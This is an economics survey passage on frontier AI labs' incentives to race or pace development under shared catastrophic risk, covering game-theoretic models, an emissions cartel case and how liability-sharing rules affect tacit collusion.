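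Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, puts numbers on the gap between racing and joint restraint. Labs choose how much of their computing power goes to capability research. Each counts only its own share of the danger this adds, while earlier arrival improves its odds of winning a commercial prize. With three labs, the results are:

| | Racing | Joint-profit rule |
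|---|---|---|
| Computing power for capability research | 50% | 0.06% |
| Length of the takeoff period | 18 months | 69 months |
| Chance of catastrophe | 75% | 6% |

The takeoff period runs from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The figures in the racing column are mostly assumptions. The 18 months and 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan sets the strength of the contest so that racing labs put 50% of their computing power into capability research. At that strength, two labs would put in 11% and four would put in 95%, the most the model allows.

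Gan also finds that labs offset extra safety by racing faster. If every lab must raise the share of computing power it uses for safety from 5% to 25%, racing labs increase capability research from 50% to 75%. The chance of catastrophe still falls from 75% to 53.6%. Making safety research 25% more productive would lower the risk to 63% if the labs kept the same pace, but they speed up, so it falls only to 66%. Labs that colluded over safety spending alone would probably lose part of the benefit in the same way.

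### Can one lab's restraint slow the others?

According to UChicago Harris, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model implies that if one firm can credibly commit to investing more in safety and moving more slowly, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them may be better off. This does not happen in the two-force illustration, because a lab deciding alone chooses B + b whatever its rival does.

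In Gan's model, when one of N equal labs in a race holds back slightly, the others slow down only if the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times what each lab keeps whether or not it wins. If the prize is smaller, they speed up. With two labs, the prize is always large enough. With three, it must be worth more than 3 times what each lab keeps, and with five, more than 15 times. In Gan's three-lab case, a bigger cut by one lab makes its rivals slow down, but only part of the way, so it achieves much less than a rule that binds everyone.

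This kind of commitment also differs from tacit collusion, because a lab that has bound itself to be careful cannot retaliate by dropping its safety work. Its rivals therefore have less to fear from racing. Fudenberg and Koh study the case in which two labs can keep responding to each other's pace.

Experimental evidence suggests that a lab's position in the race also matters. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development under three levels of maximum risk. Falling behind led participants to choose unsafe development. Companies have boards and lawyers and may behave differently from individual participants, but the finding suggests that the lab trailing in a race is most likely to break a shared safety standard.

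### Releasing before testing is finished

Time spent on testing is part of a lab's safety level, and competition can also produce too little or too much of it. In Choi and colleagues' model, each of two firms can release its AI system immediately or spend a period testing it first. If both systems prove safe, a firm that released first keeps more than half of the market.

Suppose that a safe model with the market to itself earns 1 per period and an unsafe one costs its developer 4.6. With a 20% chance of being unsafe, an untested release loses 0.12 on average. Tests catch every flaw, the first mover keeps 70% of the market, and the discount factor is 0.9. Colluding labs would both test. A lab that releases early instead gains an extra fifth of next period's market whenever both models are safe:

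- If the two models' risks are independent, both are safe 64% of the time, and the head start is worth 0.9 × 0.64 × 0.2 = 0.115. That is less than 0.12, so a lab tests if it expects its rival to test. If it expects its rival to release early, the two would share the market and the expected loss, which falls to 0.06, and it releases early as well.
- If the correlation is 0.5, both are safe 72% of the time and the head start is worth 0.130. Each lab then releases early whatever it expects the other to do.

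When labs rush only because they expect others to rush, Choi and colleagues call it a race driven by the fear of missing out. These labs may keep testing without any threat of retaliation, as long as they are confident that the others will too.

The example also complicates the argument about shared accidents. Similar technology makes one lab's accident worse for the other, but it also makes it more likely that both models are safe, which is when a head start is valuable. Choi and colleagues find that more correlation makes a race to the bottom more likely.

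The opposite problem arises when tests are unreliable and the labs' models are very similar. Releasing one model then reveals a lot about the other, so each lab would like its rival to take the risk. Labs maximizing their joint profit would sometimes both release at once, while competing labs would hold back. If the competing labs learned to collude, they would test less before release.

### Which choices the firms coordinate

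Schinkel and Spiegel ask a related question about sustainability improvements, such as lower emissions or better animal welfare. In their model, two firms first decide how much to invest in sustainability and then how much to produce. Customers pay more for a more sustainable product, and the two products are partial substitutes. The table applies their formulas, in arbitrary units, to products halfway between unrelated and identical, with a low cost of investment.

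| What the firms coordinate | Investment | Output per firm | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 74 | 70 | 2,098 |
| Investment only | 47 | 59 | 2,353 |
| Output only | 100 | 67 | 1,667 |
| Both | 50 | 50 | 2,500 |

When firms coordinate their investment in sustainability, they stop using it to take customers from each other, so they invest less. If they coordinate only output, they can't expand freely, so they compete harder over sustainability. Schinkel and Spiegel find this ranking of investment throughout their basic model, and argue that competition authorities have it backwards when they tolerate agreements on sustainability but not on output.

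For AI, this means labs that held back output might invest more in safety, as long as they still competed over it. But they might not want to hold back output, because coordinating output alone earns each firm less than open competition in this example (see the profit column). It becomes worthwhile only if investment costs about twice as much. *Production Agreements, Sustainability Investments, and Consumer Welfare*, which extends the model to investments that also change production costs, likewise finds that output agreements are unprofitable for firms when they benefit consumers.

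The ranking can change if one firm's investment also makes customers willing to pay more for its rival's product. Schinkel and Spiegel let s be this spillover, as a fraction of the benefit to the investing firm, and γ be the degree to which the products are substitutes, from 0 to 1. Coordinating investment raises it above the competitive level only if s is greater than γ/2, which is 0.25 in the example. s and γ represent the same two forces as B and b. The model leaves out people who do not buy the product, which is a serious omission for AI safety.

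They also show that firms can sustain joint restraint on investment only if they can change their investment later. In the two-force illustration, let ρ be the chance each year that both labs are stuck with their current safety levels. The critical discount factor becomes 1/(2 − ρ), which is 0.5 if they can always adjust, 0.67 if ρ is 0.5 and 0.91 if ρ is 0.9. If they can never adjust, neither can retaliate. Labs can cancel a round of testing much faster than they can build a safety team, so it may be easier to punish a lab that skimps than one that does more than its share.

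### The carmakers that agreed not to clean better

In July 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and the Volkswagen group €875 million for colluding over emissions technology. According to JURIST's *European Commission imposes €875 million fine on BMW, Volkswagen* (2021), German carmakers held frequent technical meetings between June 2009 and October 2014 about removing nitrogen oxides from diesel exhaust. They had the technology to clean the exhaust better than the law required, but agreed not to compete on it. They exchanged sensitive information and settled on the size of the tanks for AdBlue, the fluid that neutralizes the gases. CleanTechnica's *European Commission Fines Car Manufacturers €875 Million For Antitrust Violations* reports that Daimler also took part but escaped a fine because it had revealed the cartel to the Commission.

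Slaughter and May's *Competition & Regulatory Newsletter* (2021) describes the decision as the Commission's first fine solely for collusion to restrict a technical development. The carmakers' conduct is the clearest real case of firms colluding to hold quality down while obeying emissions rules. It fits the illustration with b larger than B, since any of the carmakers could have advertised a cleaner car, and most of the harm from dirty exhaust fell on people who had not bought the cars.

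The carmakers colluded explicitly, in meetings that removed their uncertainty about what the others would do. Labs colluding tacitly would have no meetings and no agreed measure of safety, but a legal minimum could serve as the measure. If the law required a specific set of tests before release, each lab could do exactly those tests and expect its rivals to do the same. The minimum would still rule out the worst conduct, but it could also lead every lab to do no more than the law requires.

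## Pacing development when a disaster would ruin every lab

In a one-shot race, a lab commits to a speed before it sees what its rivals do, but real labs can change speed at any time. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh find that this flexibility can be enough for two profit-maximizing firms to pace themselves without a contract or government enforcement, but only if racing is dangerous enough. Over a wide range of danger levels, each firm must also expect the other to hold back.

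### The model

Each lab chooses a speed between 0 and 1 at which its capability grows. A disaster can ruin both labs only while the frontier, meaning the leading lab's capability, is above a safety threshold. The threshold represents the state of alignment research or how ready institutions are, and it rises at a constant speed g between 0 and 1.

The hazard depends on how far the frontier is above the threshold, not on whether labs are still advancing it. A lab that pauses too late therefore stays in danger until safety catches up.

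Until a disaster happens, a lab with capability A whose rival has capability A′ earns exp(αA − βA′) per unit of time. The lab's profit rises at rate α with its own capability and falls at rate β with its rival's. Since α is larger than β, both labs earn more when they advance together. They discount future profits at rate r, pay nothing for development, and see each other's capabilities immediately.

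Fudenberg and Koh compare two plans. Under the racing plan, a lab always develops at full speed. Under the pacing plan, tied labs race up to the safety threshold and then follow it at speed g. Tied labs slightly above the threshold pause, and those far above it give up on safety and race. A lab that has fallen behind races to catch up, while the leader decides whether to wait for it.

For two labs that start level on the threshold, and a hazard λ that is the same at any distance above it, the plans are worth the following per unit of current profit:

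- both pace: 1/(r − g(α − β))
- both race: 1/(r − (α − β) + λ)

If the hazard grows with distance, Fudenberg and Koh replace λ with an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make racing worth the same. Their main result divides this number into three ranges:

- below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not
- from there up to (1 − g)α, both are equilibria
- above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and the racing plan is not

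An equilibrium here is a pair of plans that neither lab would want to abandon in any situation that could arise, including those where one lab is ahead.

### A worked example

If α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.0. With a decade as the unit of time, the labs discount the future at 30% a year, and their profits grow at 10% a year if both race and 5% if both pace. The cutoffs are then hazards of 5% and 10% a year.

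Pacing is worth 0.400, or four years of current profits. The hazard doesn't change this value because labs that pace never run the risk. The last two columns of the table show what the labs would get if they had to fix their speeds at the start and could never respond to each other.

| Hazard | Both pace | Both race | Race while the rival paces | Pace while the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
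| 0.3 | 0.400 | 0.435 | 0.556 | 0.303 |
| 0.7 | 0.400 | 0.370 | 0.455 | 0.270 |
| 1.2 | 0.400 | 0.313 | 0.370 | 0.238 |

At a hazard of 0.3, both labs earn more by racing, even after allowing for the chance of ruin, so they are not trapped in a race they would like to leave. The game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* has the same feature. Two players who always choose safe development expect 59 points each, and two who always choose unsafe development expect 68 points each multiplied by their chance of escaping disaster. Mutual safety gives the higher expected score only if the maximum risk is above about 13%.

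Labs with fixed speeds would be in a prisoner's dilemma at 0.7 but not at 1.2, because at 1.2 a lab does better by pacing if its rival paces.

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post, accepts that a classic nuclear arms race is a prisoner's dilemma but argues that people apply the label to AI too readily. In this example, the label fits only the middle row, and only if the labs cannot respond to each other.

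### Why the cutoffs lie where they do

A lab that races from the threshold sets the frontier itself, so it faces the same hazard whether or not its rival follows. The worst its rival can do is keep up, so the lab is sure of at least the value in the "both race" column, and no plan can keep it pacing if pacing is worth less. Racing instead of pacing raises the growth rate of both labs' profits by (1 − g)(α − β), from g(α − β) to α − β. Pacing is worthwhile only if the hazard is at least as large as this increase.

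The upper cutoff depends on what a lab does when it is slightly ahead, at the threshold, and facing a rival that will race whatever happens. If the leader slows to speed g, it is safe until the rival catches up, but it gives up (1 − g)α of growth from its own capability. If the hazard is larger than that loss, the leader slows down, so it would not follow a plan to always race. In the example, slowing would be worth 0.333 if the rival never caught up. Racing is worth more than that at a hazard of 0.7 (0.370) and less at a hazard of 1.2 (0.313).

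The gap between the two cutoffs is (1 − g)β, which is what a lab gains when its rival slows down as well. Fiercer rivalry widens this middle range. If β were 1.8 instead of 1, the cutoffs would be 0.1 and 1.0, and both outcomes would be possible at nearly every hazard below the upper cutoff.

The argument for the upper cutoff works only if one lab is ahead. If two labs are exactly level and one is racing, the other cannot reduce the danger by slowing down, because the racing lab sets the frontier. The lab that slows down only falls behind, and at a hazard of 1.2 its value drops from 0.313 to 0.238. A high hazard therefore rules out a strategy of racing in every situation, but it does not prove that two level labs would slow down.

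### A late start or a large lead

The pacing plan does not always lead to pacing, because labs already above the safety threshold must wait for safety to catch up, and they lose growth and run a risk while they wait. In the example with a hazard of 0.7, two equally advanced labs will wait only if safety can catch up within about eight months, while at a hazard of 1.2 they will wait for up to 22 months. If catching up would take longer, both labs keep racing, even though they would have paced if they had started in time.

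A large lead has a similar effect. At 0.7, a leader on the threshold will let its rival catch up only if its lead is less than about a year of full-speed development. With a larger lead, the safe future it would share with its rival is too far off to make up for the lost advantage. At 1.2, the leader slows down whatever the size of its lead.

So labs have the best chance of pacing development when their capabilities are similar and the danger has only just begun. Agreeing that racing is dangerous would help little once one lab was far ahead or capability had advanced well beyond safety.

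### When the threat of a race sustains pacing

In the repeated games of earlier sections, a lab that deviated gained for one period before its rivals retaliated. Here the rival responds at once, so the deviating lab never builds a lead. At a hazard of 0.7, pacing is worth 0.400 to a lab. Racing would be worth 0.455 if the rival never responded, but it is worth only 0.370 when the rival responds immediately. If the rival were slow to detect racing, the lab would again be tempted to race.

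Fudenberg and Koh prove a general version of this. A grim trigger can sustain permanent pacing exactly when each lab values joint pacing at least as much as joint racing at every level of capability the labs will reach. If this condition fails, no other threat can sustain permanent pacing. The result holds without exponential profits, but only if the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α. Above that level the threat would not be believable, because a lab in the lead would rather slow down than carry it out.

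Above the upper cutoff, the threat of retaliation is also unnecessary. At a hazard of 1.2, a lab that raced against a rival committed to pacing would get 0.370, so it would not want to race even if nobody retaliated. It would pace because it feared the disaster rather than its rival, so this is not tacit collusion in the sense used here. The threat of retaliation sustains pacing only in the middle range.

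Labs might also collude by taking turns, with one racing while the other waits. Fudenberg and Koh construct an equilibrium of this kind that is less safe than pacing but more profitable for both labs. It requires a hazard in the middle range and r + λ < α. The example fails this test at a discount rate of 30% a year, but with a hazard of 0.7 it would pass at 12%. The result probably depends heavily on the exponential profit function. When r + λ < α, the profits of a lab that races alone grow faster than discounting and the hazard together reduce their value, and no real company can expect that to continue for long.

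### Faster safety progress and greater patience

Faster safety progress favors pacing. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs in the example fall to 0.2 and 0.4. At a hazard of 0.3, racing was previously the only possible outcome, but now both racing and pacing are possible. A hazard of 0.7 moves from the middle range to the top one.

Faster safety progress has two opposing effects on a lab's incentive to race. It makes racing safer, because a racing lab gets ahead of safety more slowly. But it also lets pacing labs move faster, so they give up less growth. Fudenberg and Koh show that the second effect is larger if the hazard, after any initial jump, rises no more than proportionally with how far the lab is ahead of safety.

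That assumption matters because if the hazard rose with the square of the distance, and safety were already moving almost as fast as a racing lab, further safety progress would make racing more attractive. The lab would pull ahead so slowly that it faced hardly any danger. Even if the hazard starts at zero and rises in proportion to distance, racing can remain an equilibrium however close g comes to 1, provided the hazard rises slowly enough.

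Patience matters less here than in ordinary collusion. If the hazard is constant, the cutoffs do not depend on the discount rate r. Patience matters only if the hazard grows with distance, because a patient lab gives more weight to the later, more dangerous years of a race. Suppose the hazard starts at zero and rises by 6.41 for each unit of distance. The effective hazard is then 0.9 at a discount rate of 30% a year, which is in the middle range, and about 1.12 at 20%, which is above the upper cutoff.

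### How much risk an equilibrium can carry

The three ranges apply to plans that depend only on where the labs and the threshold stand now. Plans could also depend on everything that has happened before, which allows many more equilibria. Fudenberg and Koh therefore look for limits that hold in every equilibrium.

If the hazard λ is below the lower cutoff and r + λ exceeds (α² + β²)/(α − β), labs that start level on the threshold race forever in every equilibrium. In the example that fraction is 5, so at a hazard of 0.3 the labs would have to discount the future at more than 47% a year to meet the second condition. At a discount rate of 30% a year they still cannot sustain permanent pacing, but the theorem does not rule out some lesser restraint.

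For higher hazards, Fudenberg and Koh prove an upper limit on the chance of disaster by any given date. A lab can always pause and leave its rival in front. The rival then controls the danger, and since a disaster would ruin both labs, the rival's wish to survive partly protects the lab that paused. The option to pause therefore guarantees each lab a minimum value, which rules out any equilibrium so risky that a lab would get less. The proof requires g to be above 0.5 and r to be above α.

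The ceiling can be too loose to be useful. With g = 0.8 and the other numbers unchanged, a constant hazard of 1 is well above the upper cutoff of 0.4. But the paper's formulas then give a guaranteed minimum no better than the value of racing, and a ceiling equal to the risk that two racing labs would run. The ceiling gets tighter only at much higher hazards. At moderate hazards, the reason to expect restraint is the pacing plan itself, not these limits.

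### How the assumptions affect the result

The model probably requires a higher risk of disaster than most labs believe they face. If racing doubled profits every year and developing safely meant moving at half the speed of a racing lab, the lower cutoff would be a hazard of 0.35 a year, or about a 29% annual chance of disaster. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models rivalry between countries, treats 15% as an evidence-based estimate of the tail risk of a catastrophe, but notes that the underlying studies are highly uncertain. Spread over five years, 15% is a hazard of about 0.03 a year.

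Profits cannot keep doubling, and the required hazard falls as their growth slows. Labs might also care about more than lost profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that this would make pacing easier. In the worked example with a hazard of 0.3, pacing becomes at least as good as racing if a lab counts a disaster as a loss of 2.7 years of profits beyond its lost future earnings. Executives and staff who expect to suffer in the disaster could easily put the extra loss that high, but this matters only if their views decide what the company does.

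The model treats development as free, which makes racing look too attractive. Suppose developing at full speed takes a fifth of a lab's profits and developing at half speed takes a tenth. At a hazard of 0.3, pacing is then worth 0.360 and racing 0.348, and the lower cutoff falls from 0.5 to 0.22. Only future costs count, though, because money already spent on data centers is gone whether the lab races or not.

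In the model, the safety threshold rises at the same speed, g, whatever the labs do. In practice, labs fund some safety research from their own budgets, so pacing could slow that research by reducing their revenue. If g fell from 0.5 to 0.3 as a result, the cutoffs would rise to 0.7 and 1.4, and at a hazard of 0.7 pacing would be worth no more than racing.

Labs also have too little reason to pay for faster safety progress. Raising g from 0.5 to 0.6 increases the value of pacing from 0.400 to 0.417, a gain of two months of current profits for each lab. Neither lab would pay more than two months' profits for the research, although it is worth four months' profits to the two together. Labs racing at a constant hazard gain nothing from a higher g, so they would not fund research that could make pacing worthwhile. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* also takes the speed of safety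 learning as given, and suggests letting each player choose how much to invest in it, with diminishing returns. Players that invest different amounts would then face different risks.

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study a related model in which labs cannot restart once they have stopped. With two labs that see each other's decisions immediately, the race never goes beyond the point where a lab would rather stop than continue against a rival that stays at its present level. They argue that the same limit holds for any number of labs, because each lab that stops knows that the others will see it, and the last one left has no reason to go on. This reasoning holds only if every lab is certain that all the others reason the same way, which is a strong assumption for five or six companies.

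New entrants are a harder problem because neither model includes them. If the leading labs slowed to half speed, an outsider four months behind and moving at full speed would catch up in eight months. After that, the outsider would set the frontier, and the leaders' restraint would no longer keep anyone safe.

### When labs disagree about the hazard

Both labs in the model know the hazard, but the heads of real labs disagree about it. Suppose that lab 1 believes it is 1.2 and lab 2 believes it is 0.3. Lab 2 values racing at 0.435 and pacing at 0.400, so it races. Lab 1 would much prefer that both paced, but slowing down alone would put it behind without preventing the disaster it expects, so it races too.

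Pacing is therefore possible only if the more optimistic lab's estimate is above the lower cutoff. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* has a similar condition. Each player has a threshold of risk above which pausing is its best response, and both put safety first only when each is above its own. *Competitively Irresponsible* (Polborn 2025) likewise finds that the most reckless player alone determines the outcome. It starts from the physicists of 1942, some of whom feared that a nuclear explosion would set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere. American caution would not have helped if the German project had gone ahead.

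In Polborn's model, adding players makes them less reckless, but when labs honestly disagree about the hazard, adding labs raises the chance that at least one estimates it to be below the cutoff. If each lab independently has a 20% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is 36% with two labs and 67% with five. Labs that read the same research won't form independent views, so the real increase would be smaller.

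Evidence of danger therefore does the most good when it persuades the most optimistic lab. Raising lab 2's estimate from 0.3 to 0.6 would make pacing possible, while raising lab 1's further would change nothing.

Despair can make labs race for longer, just as optimism can. In *Racing to Ruin*, the danger comes only from further development, so it ends when everybody stops. Fudenberg and Koh also consider a danger that remains afterwards. In that case, a lab weighs how much danger further progress would add, and a higher overall level of danger makes labs race for longer because they have less of a future to protect. A lab chief who thinks disaster is likely no matter what the labs do has little reason to hold back.

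Labs could also agree about the hazard but disagree about where the safety threshold is. Under the pacing plan, a lab below the threshold races up to it. A lab that believed safety research was further along would race in good faith, and a more pessimistic rival would see a deviation and start racing in response.

### Why expectations decide the middle range

Between the two cutoffs, labs will pace or race according to what they expect each other to do, so either expectation is self-fulfilling. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with α, β, r and g as before and an effective hazard of 0.9. One lab is on the safety threshold with a lead of 0.1, which is about a year of full-speed development. It can race at once, which is worth 0.345, or slow down and let its rival catch up. If it expects the rival to keep racing after drawing level, slowing down is worth 0.340, so it races. If it expects both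 labs to pace from then on, slowing down is worth 0.370 under the paper's formulas, so it slows down, even though the technology and the market are the same.

In the middle range, a leader's slowdown does not by itself change what its rival wants to do. This qualifies Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' more hopeful result about credible commitments to caution.

Some lab chiefs have made statements that fit the middle range. *Racing to Ruin* recounts that at Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to reach. A lab in a true prisoner's dilemma would keep racing even if all its rivals paused, so a sincere willingness to pause with the others suggests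 a coordination problem. But such statements don't commit a lab to anything, and one that hoped its rivals would slow down first might say the same.

How much trust would be enough? In *Racing to Ruin*, each lab thinks that its rival may be of a type that never stops. In the paper's illustration the hazard is ten times the discount rate, and news that a rival has stopped takes time to arrive. With an average delay of two units of time, the paper's formulas give these results:

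| Chance that the rival is willing to stop | Outcome |
|---|---|
| below about 9% | every lab races until disaster |
| about 9% to 17% | willing labs either stop at once or never stop |
| above about 17% | willing labs mostly stop |

In the top range of trust, the chance that two willing labs still race forever falls as trust grows. That chance is at most about 4% if each lab thinks the other is as likely to be willing as not. The trust thresholds are low in that illustration because stopping preserves a very valuable future. A lower hazard would require more trust.

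The result is similar in the example with a small lead. Suppose the leader slows down, but resumes racing if its rival catches up and does not slow down too. A failed attempt lowers the leader's payoff by about 0.005 and a successful one raises it by about 0.025, so the leader should try if it thinks the chance of success is above roughly 17%. With a lead of half a year, a chance of about 7% would be enough. With a lead of three years, the leader should not slow down even if it were certain that the rival would join in.

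## How liability for cumulative harm changes the stability of collusion

In the pacing model, a lab loses from the harm it causes only if a disaster ruins it. Courts can also make labs pay damages for smaller harms, which changes what a lab earns from colluding, deviating and competing. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), which is about frontier AI, notes that traditional economic models show surprisingly little interaction between liability law and market structure. But research on tacit collusion suggests that how courts assign damages sometimes matters a little, so a competition authority may not always be able to ignore it.

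The papers that connect liability with collusion do not model AI. Their examples are mostly drugs and pollution, so their results apply to labs only by analogy. The papers also assume that firms pay everything they owe, which a lab might be unable to do after a large accident.

### Proportional and cumulative harm

Harm is proportional to output when every unit adds the same expected damage. For example, if an AI coding assistant wipes a customer's files once in every million tasks, doubling the number of tasks doubles the number of lost files. Friehe, Langlais and Schulte (2019) describe proportional harm as the traditional assumption in the economics of product liability in *Product liability when cumulative harm is incurred*.

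Harm is cumulative when it grows faster than total output. Fake product reviews written by AI could be an example. A few do little damage because shoppers can rely on the genuine reviews, but each further batch makes all reviews less trustworthy. Any one shopper might find it hard to sue over this. *Artificial Intelligence and Aggregate Litigation* (2026) points out that aggregate conduct can do substantial collective harm even when no individual has a valid claim.

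The models below assume that cumulative harm grows with the square of output, so doubling output quadruples the harm. Harm cannot keep growing this way forever. For example, once shoppers ignore reviews altogether, more fake reviews do no further damage.

### Strict liability and negligence

Friehe (2014), in *Tacit collusion and liability rules*, compares strict liability, under which a firm pays for harm regardless of the care it took, with negligence, under which it pays only if its care fell below a required standard. The two rules affect tacit collusion equally in his product-liability model, but collusion is more likely under strict liability in his environmental-liability model. He attributes the difference to the shape of the firms' cost functions. According to Baumann and colleagues' summary, the rules are equivalent when harm is proportional to output, and strict liability makes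 collusion more likely when harm grows more than proportionally with output.

The earlier example of three labs with a = 120 shows why the shape of costs matters. The numbers are not Friehe's. Suppose every lab meets the standard under negligence at no cost and so pays nothing. Under strict liability, a lab that supplies q pays either 30 per unit or q²/2 in total.

| | Collusive output | Deviation output | Gain from deviating | Yearly loss afterwards | Critical discount factor |
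|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | 20 | 40 | 400 | 300 | 0.571 |
| Strict liability, 30 per unit | 15 | 30 | 225 | 169 | 0.571 |
| Strict liability, q²/2 | 17.1 | 28.6 | 196 | 165 | 0.543 |

Paying 30 per unit has the same effect on a lab as customers valuing the product at 30 less. Either change makes the market less profitable but leaves the threshold the same, because the threshold does not depend on a.

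When damages rise with the square of output, each extra unit costs a lab more than the last. A lab that deviates from collusion raises its output from 17.1 units to 28.6, which nearly triples its damages. Once all labs return to competition, each produces only 24 units. Compared with negligence, the gain from deviating therefore falls by 51%, while the later loss from competition falls by only 45%, so collusion becomes easier to sustain.

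The effect on collusion is not a strong argument for negligence. Friehe, Langlais and Schulte report that strict liability is better for society than negligence or no liability if only customers suffer cumulative harm. They find that this ranking can reverse because of harm to third parties, not because of collusion.

### When courts cannot tell whose product did the harm

In Friehe's model, each firm causes separate harm. But a shopper misled by a fake review usually cannot tell which lab's model wrote it, and no single lab causes the general loss of trust in reviews. Baumann and colleagues study this kind of joint harm, for which courts hold the whole industry strictly liable and divide the damages among the firms.

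The best-known case is *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Several companies had sold the drug DES to pregnant women to prevent miscarriage. The children developed medical conditions years later, when nobody could establish which company had made the pills a particular mother took. The court divided the damages by market share. In other cases, the harm itself is impossible to separate. Gasoline containing the additive MTBE polluted groundwater after different refiners' products had been mixed in storage. In Paris, 97 people living near Orly airport sued six airlines over the combined noise of their planes.

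The main alternative to this market-share rule is the per-capita rule, under which all the firms pay equally. This is the usual default in France and several other European countries. Firms cannot always predict which rule a court will use. In French lawsuits over DES, a Paris appeal court divided damages equally in 2012, but a Versailles appeal court divided them by market share in 2016.

Baumann and colleagues allow for any mixture of the two rules. If lab i supplies qᵢ out of a total Q, its share of the damages is

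γ × qᵢ/Q + (1 − γ) × 1/n

where γ is the weight on market share, from 0 to 1. A lab that supplies half of the output of a three-lab industry would pay 33% of the damages at γ = 0, 42% at γ = 0.5 and 50% at γ = 1. γ can also represent the chance that a court will choose the market-share rule.

Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, lists market-share liability among the traditional doctrines that courts might apply to AI. Applying it would not be simple, because courts would have to decide whether to measure output in tokens, customers or revenue. Companies that host cheap open models would owe much more if courts used tokens than if they used revenue.

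Parties other than the rival labs could also be defendants. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that responsibility for AI harm is spread across model developers, application builders, deployers and users. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) proposes dividing damages among these parties in proportion to how far each party's intentions shaped the harmful output. Its model is the US Superfund program for cleaning up polluted sites, in which each contributor pays its share unless it can prove that it owes less. Baumann and colleagues' formula covers only the damages owed by competing labs.

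### Why the sharing rule does not matter for proportional harm

Colluding labs earn the same under either rule, because together they pay all the damages and they split the total equally. The rule affects only the profit from deviating and the profit after retaliation. With three labs, a = 120 and harm of 30 per unit, collusion earns each lab 675, and the other profits are:

| Weight on market share | Deviation profit | Profit after retaliation | Gain from deviating | Yearly loss afterwards | Critical discount factor |
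|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0 (per-capita) | 1,300 | 206 | 625 | 469 | 0.571 |
| γ = 0.5 | 1,075 | 375 | 400 | 300 | 0.571 |
| γ = 1 (market-share) | 900 | 506 | 225 | 169 | 0.571 |

Under the per-capita rule, a deviating lab pays for only a third of the extra harm it causes, and its rivals pay for the rest, so it expands from 15 units to 40. Under the market-share rule, it pays for all the extra harm and expands only to 30. The market-share rule therefore makes deviation less tempting.

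But moving to the market-share rule also makes retaliation milder. When all three labs compete under the per-capita rule, each passes two thirds of the liability for its extra harm to the other two, so they all overproduce. The market-share rule stops this. Each lab supplies 22.5 units instead of 27.5, and competition hurts the labs less.

These two effects cancel exactly, because the gain from deviating and the later loss both depend on the square of how much labs expand supply. Under the per-capita rule, the deviating lab adds 25 units and gains 25² = 625. After retaliation, each lab supplies 12.5 units more than it did under collusion and loses 3 × 12.5² ≈ 469. Under the market-share rule, the expansions are 15 and 7.5 units, which are 60% of those under the per-capita rule, so the gain and the loss both fall to 36% of what they were.

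*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), which models AI but not collusion, has a comparable result. When the company that provides a model becomes liable for accidents, it may charge the companies that build on the model higher access fees, leaving everyone's safety investment and profits unchanged. In other cases, safety investment rises or falls, depending on the nature of safety-related costs.

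### Why it matters for cumulative harm

Now let total harm be (h/2)Q², where h is the harm parameter. Baumann and colleagues' critical discount factor, slightly rearranged, is

A² / (A² + B)

- A = 2(n + 1) + h(2 + γ(n − 1))
- B = 4(2 + h)(2n + h(1 + γ(n − 1)))

For three labs, h = 1 and the per-capita rule, A is 10 and B is 84, so the threshold is 100/184, or 0.543. Under the market-share rule, A is 12 and B is 108, which gives 144/252, or 0.571. With a = 120, collusion earns each lab 800, and the other profits are:

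| Weight on market share | Deviation profit | Profit after retaliation | Gain from deviating | Yearly loss afterwards | Critical discount factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0 (per-capita) | 1,410 | 288 | 610 | 512 | 0.543 |
| γ = 0.5 | 1,208 | 476 | 408 | 324 | 0.558 |
| γ = 1 (market-share) | 1,067 | 600 | 267 | 200 | 0.571 |

As before, a higher γ reduces both the gain from deviating and the loss that follows. This time the loss falls by more (61%, compared with 56% for the gain), so collusion becomes harder to sustain.

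The last unit of output does more harm when total output is high. Under the per-capita rule, total output is about 63 in the year one lab deviates and 72 once all three compete in retaliation. Labs that pass harm on to one another therefore hurt themselves most during retaliation. The market-share rule reduces this problem, which helps competing labs more than it hurts a deviating one.

Under the market-share rule, the threshold is 0.571, the same as with no liability. A lab earns q(a − Q) − (h/2)qQ under this rule, which equals q(a − (1 + h/2)Q). Liability therefore acts like a steeper demand curve, and the steepness of demand does not affect the threshold. So cumulative harm makes collusion easier only to the extent that courts divide damages equally.

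The choice between the per-capita and market-share rules has a small effect on the threshold. With five labs and h = 0.5, the threshold is 0.617 under the per-capita rule and 0.643 under the market-share rule. With three labs and h = 1, switching rules changes the threshold by 0.028. Adding a fourth lab under the market-share rule raises it by 0.039, from 0.571 to 0.610.

Under this formula, the choice of rule never changes the threshold by more than removing one lab would. Baumann and colleagues require h to be below 2/(n − 2), because otherwise competing labs would make losses under the per-capita rule. At that limit, the per-capita rule lowers the threshold to exactly what it would be with one lab fewer and no liability.

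Harm is already severe when h = 1. Three colluding labs pay a quarter of their revenue in damages, and three competing labs pay three quarters under the per-capita rule. Even then, the choice of liability rule matters to the stability of full collusion only if the labs' effective discount factor is between 0.543 and 0.571. Baumann and colleagues suggest that competition authorities should concentrate on markets with cumulative harm, where collusion is easier to sustain. For AI, the number of serious competitors and the chance of a breakthrough probably matter more.

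### Output, harm and the choice of rule

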